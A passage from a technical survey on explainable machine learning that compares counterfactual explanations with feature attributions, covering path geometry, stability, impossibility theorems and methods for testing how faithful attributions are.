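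FACE returns the shortest path to each candidate and treats the paths as unrelated. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (Sokol, Small and Xuan, 2025) compares whole paths, because someone may have to change plans halfway. One of its measures divides two paths into the same number of stretches and adds up the distances between matching points. It can therefore distinguish between paths that end at the same counterfactual. For example, one applicant might earn £3,000 more and then pay off £6,000 of debt, while another does the same in reverse order. With three stretches, their paths differ by about 8.5, in thousands of pounds.

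Another measure, *opportunity potential*, is the share of a path that also brings the person closer to a different counterfactual. For direct changes a and b from the same input, the opportunity potential of a with respect to b is (a·b)/(a·a), limited to between 0 and 1. (The published formula has a minus sign, which contradicts its derivation.) In the loan example, let a be the change (15, 0), which raises only income, and b the change (3, −6), which mostly reduces debt. Only the first fifth of a also leads towards the end of b, but all of b leads towards the end of a. An applicant unsure which plan will work would keep more options open by starting with b.

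Sokol and colleagues developed FACELIFT, which takes the nearest five or ten counterfactuals in a graph like FACE's and picks the one with the highest opportunity potential. They compared it with FACE and with GrowingSphere, which searches outwards from the input until it finds a point in another class.

| Method | German Credit, distance | German Credit, opportunity | Adult Income, distance | Adult Income, opportunity |
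|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrowingSphere | 1.68 | 0.36 | 2.64 | 0.38 |
| FACE | 2.16 | 0.31 | 3.59 | 0.30 |
| FACELIFT, 5 candidates | 2.40 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.82 |
| FACELIFT, 10 candidates | 2.54 | 0.65 | 3.90 | 0.88 |

With five candidates, FACELIFT's counterfactuals were 3 to 11 per cent farther away than FACE's, but their opportunity potential was two to three times as high. Part of this gain comes from the design, because FACELIFT selects counterfactuals by the same score used to evaluate them. The alternatives used to calculate the score also differed. FACELIFT's were its lower-ranked candidates, which may lie closer together, while those for the other methods had to be at least one unit apart.

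### The price of stability

Stability is not always desirable. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) gives the example of a study of sea turtles and climate, where counterfactuals should respond to small changes in temperature. But a loan applicant has reason to distrust advice that reverses when their income changes by a few pounds.

One remedy is to report every counterfactual whose distance is within ε of the shortest. Suppose c is the nearest counterfactual to x, at distance D, and a similar input x′ of the same class lies δ away from x. By the triangle inequality, c is at most D + δ from x′, and no counterfactual is closer to x′ than D − δ. The distance from x′ to c therefore exceeds the shortest by at most 2δ, so c is also on the list for x′ whenever δ is less than ε/2. Leofante and Potyka prove this guarantee but note that the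 list can be infinite. In the circle example, ε must be at least 0.2 for (1, 0) to appear on the list for (−0.1, 0), and at that value the list includes the entire circle.

They therefore approximate the list with at most five counterfactuals. Their algorithm takes nearby training points of the other class, keeps those that lie in sufficiently different directions, and moves each one towards the input until it is almost at the boundary. On a diabetes dataset, slightly perturbing the input changed the set of counterfactuals by an average distance of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for DiCE, an established method for producing varied counterfactuals. Their counterfactuals were also closer to the input, at an average distance of 0.52 compared with 1.06 for DiCE. The comparison did not include a method that returns only the nearest counterfactual, so it does not measure how much stability comes from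 reporting several.

A counterfactual usually needs a margin past the boundary to stay valid when the model changes. In the loan example, an income of £45,000 gives a score of exactly zero, so any retraining that lowers the applicant's score leads to another refusal. Aiming for a score of 0.5 raises the required income to £50,000 but protects against any drop of up to 0.5. For a linear score with weights w, a margin of m adds m/‖w‖ to the shortest distance. A margin also helps someone who doesn't follow the advice exactly, a problem that Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2023) address in *Generating robust counterfactual explanations*.

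Even a realistic counterfactual may have little margin. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) points out that the nearest real data point in the other class may lie just past the boundary. Kostrzewa and Zięba's results support this. The nearest training points of the target class required changes about as large as the robust methods did, but their survival rate was 12 to 18 percentage points lower on three of the four datasets.

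The most reliable method in their tests, RobX, moves a counterfactual towards a training point where the model's prediction stays confident under random noise. For every dataset and every kind of model change, at least 99.4 per cent of its counterfactuals remained valid. On a credit dataset, however, a stricter threshold raised the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without improving robustness.

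The two remedies can also conflict. The last step of Leofante and Potyka's algorithm moves each counterfactual to within 0.1 of the boundary, where retraining could easily invalidate it. Skipping this step raises the average distance on the diabetes data from 0.52 to 0.64, but leaves the counterfactuals at real data points, many of which probably lie farther past the boundary.

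## When do attributions and counterfactuals agree?

In a linear model with straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual lies along the gradient, so the feature with the largest gradient also changes most. Attributions and counterfactuals can disagree if the distance measure is different, the boundary is curved or the features are correlated.

### The metric formula for linear models

Let f(x) = w·x + b, and let the class change at zero. The nearest counterfactual under a metric G is x + v, where v minimises vᵀGv subject to f(x) + w·v = 0. As with the direction of steepest increase, the Lagrange condition makes v a multiple of G⁻¹w. The constraint fixes its size:

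v = −f(x) G⁻¹w / (wᵀG⁻¹w).

If G is the identity, this becomes −f(x)w/‖w‖². *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives the same expression for the smallest adversarial change to a linear classifier, so in this case the nearest counterfactual and the smallest adversarial example are the same point.

Suppose w = (3, 1) and f(x) = −2. Each feature's contribution to the rise of 2 in the score is its change multiplied by its weight.

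| Distance | Change in (x₁, x₂) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.6, 0.2) | (1.8, 0.2) |
| G = diag(9, 1) | (1/3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Sum of absolute changes | (2/3, 0) | (2, 0) |

Under G = diag(9, 1), a unit of x₁ is three times as long as a unit of x₂, so x₁ changes only a third as much as x₂ in the counterfactual, even though it has the larger gradient. For the same model and the same counterfactual, x₁ ranks first by gradient, x₂ ranks first by change, and the two features contribute equally.

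The sum of absolute changes does not come from a matrix G, and minimizing it usually changes only one feature. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) favours a weighted version of this sum because people understand a change more easily when it involves few features.

Setting G to the inverse of the data's covariance matrix Σ gives the *Mahalanobis distance*. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024) considers both this distance and the Euclidean distance for a linear classifier. With the Mahalanobis distance, the counterfactual change is proportional to Σw, so it can include features that the model ignores. If both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the model uses only x₁, the change is proportional to (1, 0.8). An attribution gives x₂ a score of zero, but the counterfactual changes x₂ because it usually rises with x₁.

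Attributions and counterfactuals may agree in highlighting a feature that has no statistical relationship with what the model predicts. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, so both explanations correctly give x₂ a role in the model, although x₂ alone carries no information about the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and cites proofs that gradients, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give them importance.

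### A corner that separates them

For a nonlinear model, the same calculation gives

G(c − x) = μ∇f(c)

at the nearest boundary point c, for some number μ. The gradient in this equation is the one at the counterfactual, while a gradient attribution uses the one at the original input. If the gradient turns between the two points, the explanations can disagree even under ordinary distance.

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3). The gradient there is (1, 0), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (3, 0), so x₂ seems not to matter. If the class changes once the output falls to 1, a counterfactual must have x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 2. The nearest one is (1, 2), and every counterfactual lowers x₂ by at least 1.

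Testing one feature at a time is not enough to determine how important each feature is. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) treats a feature's value as necessary to the extent that changing it alone produces counterfactuals, and as sufficient to the extent that holding it fixed prevents them. In the example, the class changes only if both features change, so neither value is necessary and each is sufficient.

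On real data, the two kinds of explanation can still agree about the most important feature. *GradCFA* (2026), a method that produces both, ranked body weight first for a network that predicts obesity levels. When weight had to stay fixed, the search for counterfactuals usually failed, with a validity score of 0.18.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attributions can fail to predict the effect of a finite change. The result covers every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Three models with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 show why.

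| Model | Score of x | Effect of raising x from 1 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | +0.2 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | −0.2 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 |

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the same score. The example extends to several features if we add up one such function per feature, because a linear method scores each function separately. The model class must include functions whose slope changes between the baseline and the input, and a small ReLU network can represent all three.

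Suppose someone sees only the score and must decide whether raising x would raise the output. If they answer yes with probability p when the score is 1, they are right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. These probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if the person ignored the score and tossed a coin. In the theorem, "no better than random guessing" means that for any decision rule, the worst success rate among models where the answer is yes and the worst among models where it is no add up to at most 1.

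This is a worst-case result, so attributions may still be informative for the networks that training usually produces. The result applies to recourse, where someone wants to know which change would improve their outcome, and to the search for spurious features. In the third model, x has a score of 1 although small changes to x have no effect.

Some tasks and model classes escape the theorem:

- In a linear model, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the slope, which predicts the effect of any change.
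- For infinitesimal changes, the gradient gives the right answer. It isn't a complete attribution, so the theorem does not cover it.
- If the user can query the model, evaluating it at 1.2 answers the question directly. A counterfactual search works this way.

The theorem also leaves out the change from the baseline to the input, which completeness covers.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about both kinds of explanation for models of tabular data. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some ways of labelling other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. Neither a gradient nor a counterfactual does this if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can match the explanation and still give almost any labels elsewhere. Proving that a counterfactual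 is the nearest one would rule out label changes closer to the input, but practical searches rarely provide such a proof.

Limits on a score's steepness and curvature make the explanations informative. Suppose the label changes when the score crosses zero. If the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and equals 0.5 at a counterfactual, every input within 0.25 of the counterfactual has the same label. If instead the score at the input is 0.5, and its gradient has length 1 there and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, then a step of length 1 against the gradient lowers the score to at most 0.5 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.25, so the label must change.

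### A counterfactual as the baseline

Since a complete attribution accounts for the change from its baseline, one way to join the two explanations is to use a counterfactual as the baseline. Zhuo and Ge's method, IG², does this in four steps:

1. Choose a reference image from another class.
2. Starting at the original image, take small steps that bring the network's internal representation closer to its representation of the reference.
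3. Use the last image as the baseline and the sequence of images as the path.
4. Add up the gradients of the original class's score along this path, and average the results over several references.

In the example max(x₁, x₂ − 1), with (0, 0) as the reference and the output as the representation, the search first lowers x₁ to about 2. It then zigzags along the fold x₁ = x₂ − 1 to the baseline (0, 1), so x₂ now receives credit. The published sum multiplies each step by the gradient at its start. Each feature moves only when its derivative is 1, so its score equals the distance it moves, and the scores are about (3, 2). They add up to about 5, but the output falls by only 3, so they are not complete, although Zhuo and Ge list completeness among the method's properties. Smaller steps would not help, because the gradient jumps each time the path crosses the fold.

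On ImageNet photographs, IG² matched human annotations of the relevant object better than Integrated Gradients did, scoring 0.81 against 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Zhuo and Ge used maps of defective silicon wafers to separate the effect of the baseline from that of the path.

| Baseline and path | Match with annotations | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
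| Black image, straight line | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Training images, straight line | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| IG² baseline, straight line | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| IG² baseline and path | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

IG² matches the annotations better almost entirely because of its baseline, while its gain in insertion comes mostly from its path. In the main comparison, a simpler method that averages Integrated Gradients over baselines from the training data did nearly as well as IG² on the same wafers, scoring 0.850, 0.883 and 0.038.

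The explanation shows why the network chose one class over another, so it also depends on the reference. For photographs containing distracting objects, explanations matched annotations better with references from similar classes than with references from unrelated classes (0.91 against 0.86). For objects on a plain background, references from unrelated classes gave the better match (0.78 against 0.76).

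Zhuo and Ge say that their baseline stays close to realistic images of the other class, but nothing in their search enforces this. The search follows gradients in pixel space, as adversarial attacks do. Zhuo and Ge also acknowledge that the baseline is not a standard counterfactual, because it need not be close to the original image.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) makes a theoretical case for counterfactual baselines in medicine. It treats the attribution from a perfect counterfactual as the ideal and proves that the largest possible error shrinks as the baseline gets closer to that counterfactual. A more distant baseline could still give a better attribution in a particular case. The proof also assumes a continuous gradient, which excludes ReLU networks.

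### Dividing the change between two known points

If a counterfactual already exists, another option is to keep it and divide the change in score among the features that differ. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) first separates the effect of each feature alone from the effects of interactions. A Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its features. Aumann-SHAP instead divides each feature's change into small steps and averages the effects of the steps over all possible orders. This gives the equal split when each feature has one step, and approaches Integrated Gradients along the straight line as the steps get smaller. The equal split and Integrated Gradients can differ greatly, as they did for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂.

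On the German Credit data, this changed the ranking of features in 12.3 per cent of cases. On a heart disease dataset, the equal split gave cholesterol a positive contribution and Aumann-SHAP a negative one. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive sign an error, but that judgement depends on accepting their way of averaging over paths.

The method adds less when features are categorical, since categories have no intermediate values. Belahcen and Mussard instead interpolate between the model's outputs at the two endpoints. If two categorical features interact and both are interpolated, the interaction grows as t₁t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the completed fractions of the two changes, and it again splits equally between them.

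### Scores from a latent-space change

Pixel scores are a poor summary of a counterfactual that makes a face look older, because the change affects many pixels at once. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, score named attributes instead, such as lipstick or glasses. They find the counterfactual by gradient ascent in a generative model's latent space, as Dombrowski and colleagues do. Separate models then estimate each attribute in the original image x and the counterfactual x′. The score of attribute a is

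gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x),

where gₐ is the estimated probability that the attribute is present. For numerical attributes, they divide the difference by the attribute's range. The attribute models can be simple logistic regressions on the latent coordinates, which makes them cheap to train.

They tested the method on celebrity portraits, with classifiers for age, attractiveness, gender and smiling. Averaged over 100 counterfactuals, the scores linked youth, attractiveness and femininity with make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows. In one portrait, the counterfactual for the gender classifier shortened the person's hair, but none of the scores measured this change because the dataset has no label for hair length. Some portraits also changed noticeably when the generator reconstructed them, before the search began.

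These scores measure how much each attribute changed, not how much the change affected the classifier. In the linear example with G = diag(9, 1), they correspond to the changes (1/3, 1) rather than the contributions (1, 1). If the generator removes make-up only because make-up is correlated with age, make-up gets a high score even if the classifier ignores it. SCE-LITE-HQ may have changed eye colour along with hair colour in the same way.

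### Changing the geometry of the data

In the examples so far, changing the metric changes the explanation but not the model. In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that predict from distances between people's brain recordings, so changing the metric also changes the model. They used structural scans (MRI) and electrical recordings (EEG) from people with and without Alzheimer's disease, and activity scans (fMRI) from people with and without autism. They represented each person as a matrix of correlations between brain regions, image patches or electrodes.

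They compared two distances between matrices. The Frobenius distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. The trace distance is half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the difference matrix. Eigenvalues of (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71) both give a Frobenius distance of 1.41, but the trace distance is 1 for the first set and 1.41 for the second. The trace distance therefore gives more weight than the Frobenius distance to differences spread over many directions.

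For each distance, the researchers trained support vector machines that classified a person by similarity to people in the training data. To score a region, they removed it from a new person's matrix and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

| | MRI | fMRI | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification score (AUC), Frobenius | 0.825 | 0.709 | 0.698 |
| Classification score (AUC), trace | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.688 |
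| Overlap between each person's ten nearest neighbours | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation of importance scores | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Rank correlation of patient–control differences in importance | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The two distances gave almost the same classification scores, but their importance rankings agreed only partly. The rankings disagreed most on the MRI patches whose importance differed most between patients and controls, which a researcher studying Alzheimer's disease would probably look at first.

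Only the classifiers' overall performance stayed the same. In a related test, they gave the same label to 95 per cent of people in the MRI data and 87 per cent in the fMRI data. Some of the disagreement in the explanations may be correct, because the classifiers make different decisions. Some may also come from the calculation, which was exact for the Frobenius distance but approximate for the trace distance. However, Amoroso and colleagues found that exact and approximate rankings agreed closely on the MRI data. Measuring how much rankings vary between classifiers trained with the same distance on different people would help to isolate the effect of geometry. The study covers only brain data and support vector machines, so it does not show how large the effect would be in neural networks.

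## How can one test whether a geometric correction makes explanations more faithful?

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a large trained network, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They change the input, the training data or the model, and compare the effect with what the attribution scores imply. A geometric correction changes which inputs or directions count towards an attribution, and the choice of inputs or directions used in a test can by itself favour or penalise the correction.

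### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test ranks the features by attribution score, replaces the highest-ranked ones first with a fill value such as grey, and records how the predicted class's probability falls as more are replaced. The test's score is the area under the probability curve, and lower is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area is better. Deletion tests whether the top-ranked features are necessary for the prediction, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that a high insertion score establishes sufficiency only for one particular sequence of altered images.

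Many images in such a sequence are off-manifold. The models fₖ = x₁ + k(2x₁ − x₂) from earlier agree on all data on the line x₂ = 2x₁, and at (1, 2) they all output 1. Setting x₂ to zero gives the unrealistic input (1, 0), where the output is 1 + 2k. The output stays at 1 when k = 0 but falls to −1,999 when k = −1,000. This fall doesn't show that x₂ carried evidence in realistic inputs. The test also penalises tangent projection. For f = x₁, the projected gradient is (0.2, 0.4), so the test deletes x₂ first, and the output doesn't change.

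The fill value affects which method scores best, even for a linear model. For f = x₁ + 3x₂ at (6, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 6 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3, so gradient times input gives the best ranking. Adding noise to x₂ moves the output three times as far as adding the same noise to x₁, which favours the plain gradient. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that the best method for linear models depends on the fill in this way. They also found that the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 changed with the fill. Insertion rankings changed less, but 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data in the network's internal representation.

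### Retraining and generative filling

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy after pixels are removed occurs because the altered images look unlike the training images. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so the altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

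Their test, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), therefore replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts as a better ranking. They checked the test on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, using the worst possible ranking, which put the informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while only useless features were being removed, but with retraining it held until 75 per cent of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. On three photograph datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

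However, because ROAR retrains the model, it measures how much information about the class remains in the data, which may differ from the information the original network used. If a model uses only x₁ and the test deletes x₁ everywhere, a retrained model can learn the same output from a second feature, x₂ = 2x₁, and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one and that redundant features can hide an effect until all of them are removed.

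Filling the gaps with a generative model keeps the original network but also changes the question, to whether a feature carries information that the rest of the input lacks. A perfect generator that sees x₁ = 1 would restore x₂ = 2, so deleting x₂ would have no effect on any model. Picard and colleagues found that inpainting did not resolve the conflict between removing information and keeping images familiar to the network.

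### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the features. *Infidelity*, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, tests whether the scores predict the size of output changes:

E[(φ · u − (f(x) − f(x − u)))²].

Here φ lists the scores per unit of each feature, and u is a random perturbation from a distribution the tester chooses. The best explanation depends on that distribution. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, it is the gradient. If the only perturbation is the whole step from input to baseline, every complete attribution has zero infidelity, so the test can't distinguish between paths. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the scores (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) all have zero infidelity.

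For small perturbations, infidelity cannot show that projecting a gradient onto the tangent directions improved it. If u is small noise with variance σ² in every direction, then f(x) − f(x − u) ≈ ∇f · u, and the infidelity of an attribution φ is about σ²‖φ − ∇f‖². This is zero for the gradient and σ²‖P⊥∇f‖² for its tangent projection, which discards the normal part. If the noise stays in the tangent directions, the infidelity is about σ²‖P(φ − ∇f)‖², which is zero for both.

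### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test the more basic claim that an attribution depends on what the network has learned. They replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the maps before and after. In a second test, they train a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

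When the network's weights were randomized, the gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed and resembled the output of an edge detector. Maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of the object. But the correlation between their signed scores before and after randomization fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that a display of absolute values would hide.

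Passing a weight-randomisation test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, since a map of random numbers computed from the weights would also pass. The result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. If a correction relies on a generative model, it would be useful to randomise the classifier while keeping the generator fixed. Any structure left in the map would then come from the generator or the image.

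### Geometric remove-and-retrain

Deleting pixels moves an image only along the coordinate axes, but the relevant feature may be a pattern spread over many pixels. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, built an artificial dataset with 64 features in which one class centres on all ones and the other on all minus ones, so the relevant direction is known. When they mixed the network's gradient with increasing amounts of noise, neither ROAR nor ROAD, which fills removed pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours, separated good directions from bad. Both failed because the features are redundant. With a variance of 0.3 per feature, any single remaining feature identifies the class about 97 per cent of the time.

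GOAR moves each image along the attribution instead:

1. Compute the attribution map of every image.
2. Subtract a multiple of the map from the image.
3. Add a little noise and remove it with a diffusion model, which brings the image back towards the data manifold.
4. Retrain, and count every image misclassified at any strength so far, because an image pushed too far can become recognisable again.

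On the artificial data, better directions caused faster and larger falls. Park and colleagues then used logistic regression models, whose true weights are known. They compared each test's results with the overlap between the attributions' top features and the true top features. The table gives the correlations. Eval-X is a variant of ROAR that uses one model trained on randomly masked inputs.

| Dataset | GOAR | ROAR | Eval-X |
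|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

A negative correlation means that the test tended to rank worse attributions higher. GOAR's weakest correlation was 0.15, for agreement on the signs of the top features in the income data. These correlations were computed from only a handful of attribution methods. The experiment also can't test corrections for curvature, because a logistic regression has flat level sets. To test such corrections, one could write down a curved function with known interactions and explain it directly, which also avoids the risk that a trained network has learned something other than the intended rule.

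GOAR needs the diffusion step, because without it the retrained network could recognise the class from the subtracted map, so every attribution method scored worse than random. The step may still fail to remove smooth, large-scale changes that lead off the manifold. Rotating the coordinates does not change GOAR's result, but rescaling a feature does, because the direction of the gradient depends on the feature's units.

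### Consistency tests for hyperbolic networks

A consistency test compares attributions in two cases that should give the same answer, so it needs no deletion or ground truth. In *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) designed two such tests for networks that compute in hyperbolic space. This space suits tree-like data because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre.

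Hyperbolic space can be described in several coordinate systems, including the Poincaré ball and the Lorentz hyperboloid. *Geometric representation invariance* requires that a network have the same input attributions in either system. Gradient methods meet this requirement because they depend only on the function. Layer-wise relevance propagation can fail it because it passes scores back through each internal operation. *Zero-curvature consistency* requires that, if an operation approaches the identity as the curvature shrinks to zero, its propagation rule approach one that leaves the scores unchanged.

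Consider a rule that meets an operation of the form "multiply the vector x by a factor that depends on its length". It passes half of the relevance straight through and divides the other half in proportion to the squared coordinates. At x = (1/4, 1/4), with incoming relevance (1, 0), this gives

(1/2, 0) + (1/4, 1/4) = (3/4, 1/4).

The Poincaré version of the computation has one such operation. The Lorentz version has two, and applying the rule twice gives (5/8, 3/8). Both results add up to 1, so checking that the total is conserved doesn't detect the inconsistency. In a numerical test with three features, the most important feature changed from the first to the second. The rule also fails at zero curvature, because it divides the scores the same way however weak the curvature is.

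Xiong and colleagues propose passing all the relevance through, which satisfies both requirements. But consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In their numerical test, the output is the first feature times a factor that depends on all three features. Setting the second feature to zero lowers the output from 0.210 to 0.203, yet the consistent rule gives that feature a score of exactly zero.

They also ran removal tests with 95 per cent intervals. The table shows the average fall in the predicted class's probability.

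| Ranking | Digits, top pixels removed (higher is better) | Digits, only top pixels kept (lower is better) | CIFAR-10, top pixels removed | CIFAR-10, only top pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent rule | 0.670 ± 0.005 | −0.003 ± 0.005 | 0.637 ± 0.020 | 0.277 ± 0.019 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.664 ± 0.005 | 0.000 ± 0.005 | 0.683 ± 0.020 | 0.495 ± 0.022 |
| Random | 0.193 ± 0.005 | 0.193 ± 0.005 | 0.664 ± 0.022 | 0.663 ± 0.022 |

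On CIFAR-10, the consistent rule was far ahead when only its top pixels were kept, but slightly below random when they were removed. Reporting only one of these tests could have made the rule look either effective or no better than random. Removing random pixels lowered the probability by 0.66, which suggests that most of the drop in the removal test comes from damaging the image, regardless of which pixels are removed.

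### When the test rewards the correction itself

Some methods optimise the same score used to evaluate them, so outscoring other methods shows that the optimisation worked. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents an attribution method built to optimise the insertion and deletion curves, then uses those curves to compare it with other methods. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method that zeroes features should in theory set the upper limit on a test that measures the effect of zeroing them.

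Smoothing an attribution map can improve its score without adding any information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished attribution maps, which improved the scores in 76 of 81 ROAR comparisons and 78 of 81 ROAD comparisons. When a map is blurry, these tests remove connected regions, which neighbouring pixels can't replace. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had an accuracy of 71 per cent after half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28 per cent after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. FRInGe's gain appeared only with its smoothing terms, so it needs checking against this effect.

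Yeh and colleagues show, however, that moderate smoothing can both make an attribution map more stable and lower its infidelity.

GOAR is itself biased towards projection, because it compares maps at equal length and then removes most off-manifold movement. For f = x₁ on the data line, a gradient of length 1 has a tangent part of length 0.45. Its projection, rescaled to length 1, moves the input more than twice as far along the line as the gradient does. GOAR would therefore rank the projection higher, even though both maps have the same tangent direction.

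### A fair comparison

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, come closest to isolating the effect of the geometry. They kept two classifiers fixed, used three image datasets and nine measures, and gave each path 100 steps. They started with attributions along a generative model's curved path and changed one component at a time. They tested the differences image by image and corrected for multiple comparisons. Each cell below shows how many of 48 tests were better, showed no clear difference, or were worse.

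| Change | Diffusion model (more curved paths) | Flow-matching model (straighter paths) |
|---|---|---|
| Straighten the path, same endpoints | 33 / 12 / 3 | 10 / 25 / 13 |
| Then swap baselines between images | 17 / 28 / 3 | 16 / 28 / 4 |
| Replace the generated path with a straight line from random noise | 40 / 8 / 0 | 23 / 20 / 5 |

Neither the curved path nor the matched baseline consistently helped, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' smaller comparison. The study does not cover geodesics in an autoencoder's latent space, such as those used in Manifold Integrated Gradients.

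This design still gives some methods an advantage. The deletion test replaced deleted pixels with the mean training colour, which is close to the centre of the noise baselines, so it may have put the usual black baseline at a disadvantage. The best method overall averaged over 16 noise baselines with 100 steps each, so it used 16 times as many classifier gradients as a single generated path. However, it also won 40 of 48 tests against a method that used the same number of gradients to average over 16 different paths from one baseline.

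A fair test of a geometric correction could build on this design as follows:

1. State whether the explanation concerns realistic changes or any change to the input, and choose perturbations to match.
2. Keep the classifier fixed. If the correction requires retraining, report the new model's accuracy and how often its predictions differ.
3. Add the parts of the correction one at a time, with the same number of gradient evaluations, and report the generator's cost separately.
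4. Include controls that copy the correction's side effects, such as a blurred version of the uncorrected map, or a random vector projected onto the same tangent space.
5. Use several fill values and at least one measure that the method neither optimises nor resembles. Tune all settings on separate images.
6. Repeat the work with independently trained generators, and give confidence intervals for the difference between methods on the same images.

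The test needs enough images for the confidence interval around the average improvement to exclude zero. Suppose a geometric correction improves a score by 0.01 on average, and the improvement varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 images, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.03, so the correction might do nothing. With 1,000 images, it runs from about 0.004 to 0.016. Testing many measures also requires a statistical adjustment for multiple comparisons, because 48 tests at the 5 per cent level would produce two or three false differences on average even if the methods were equally good.
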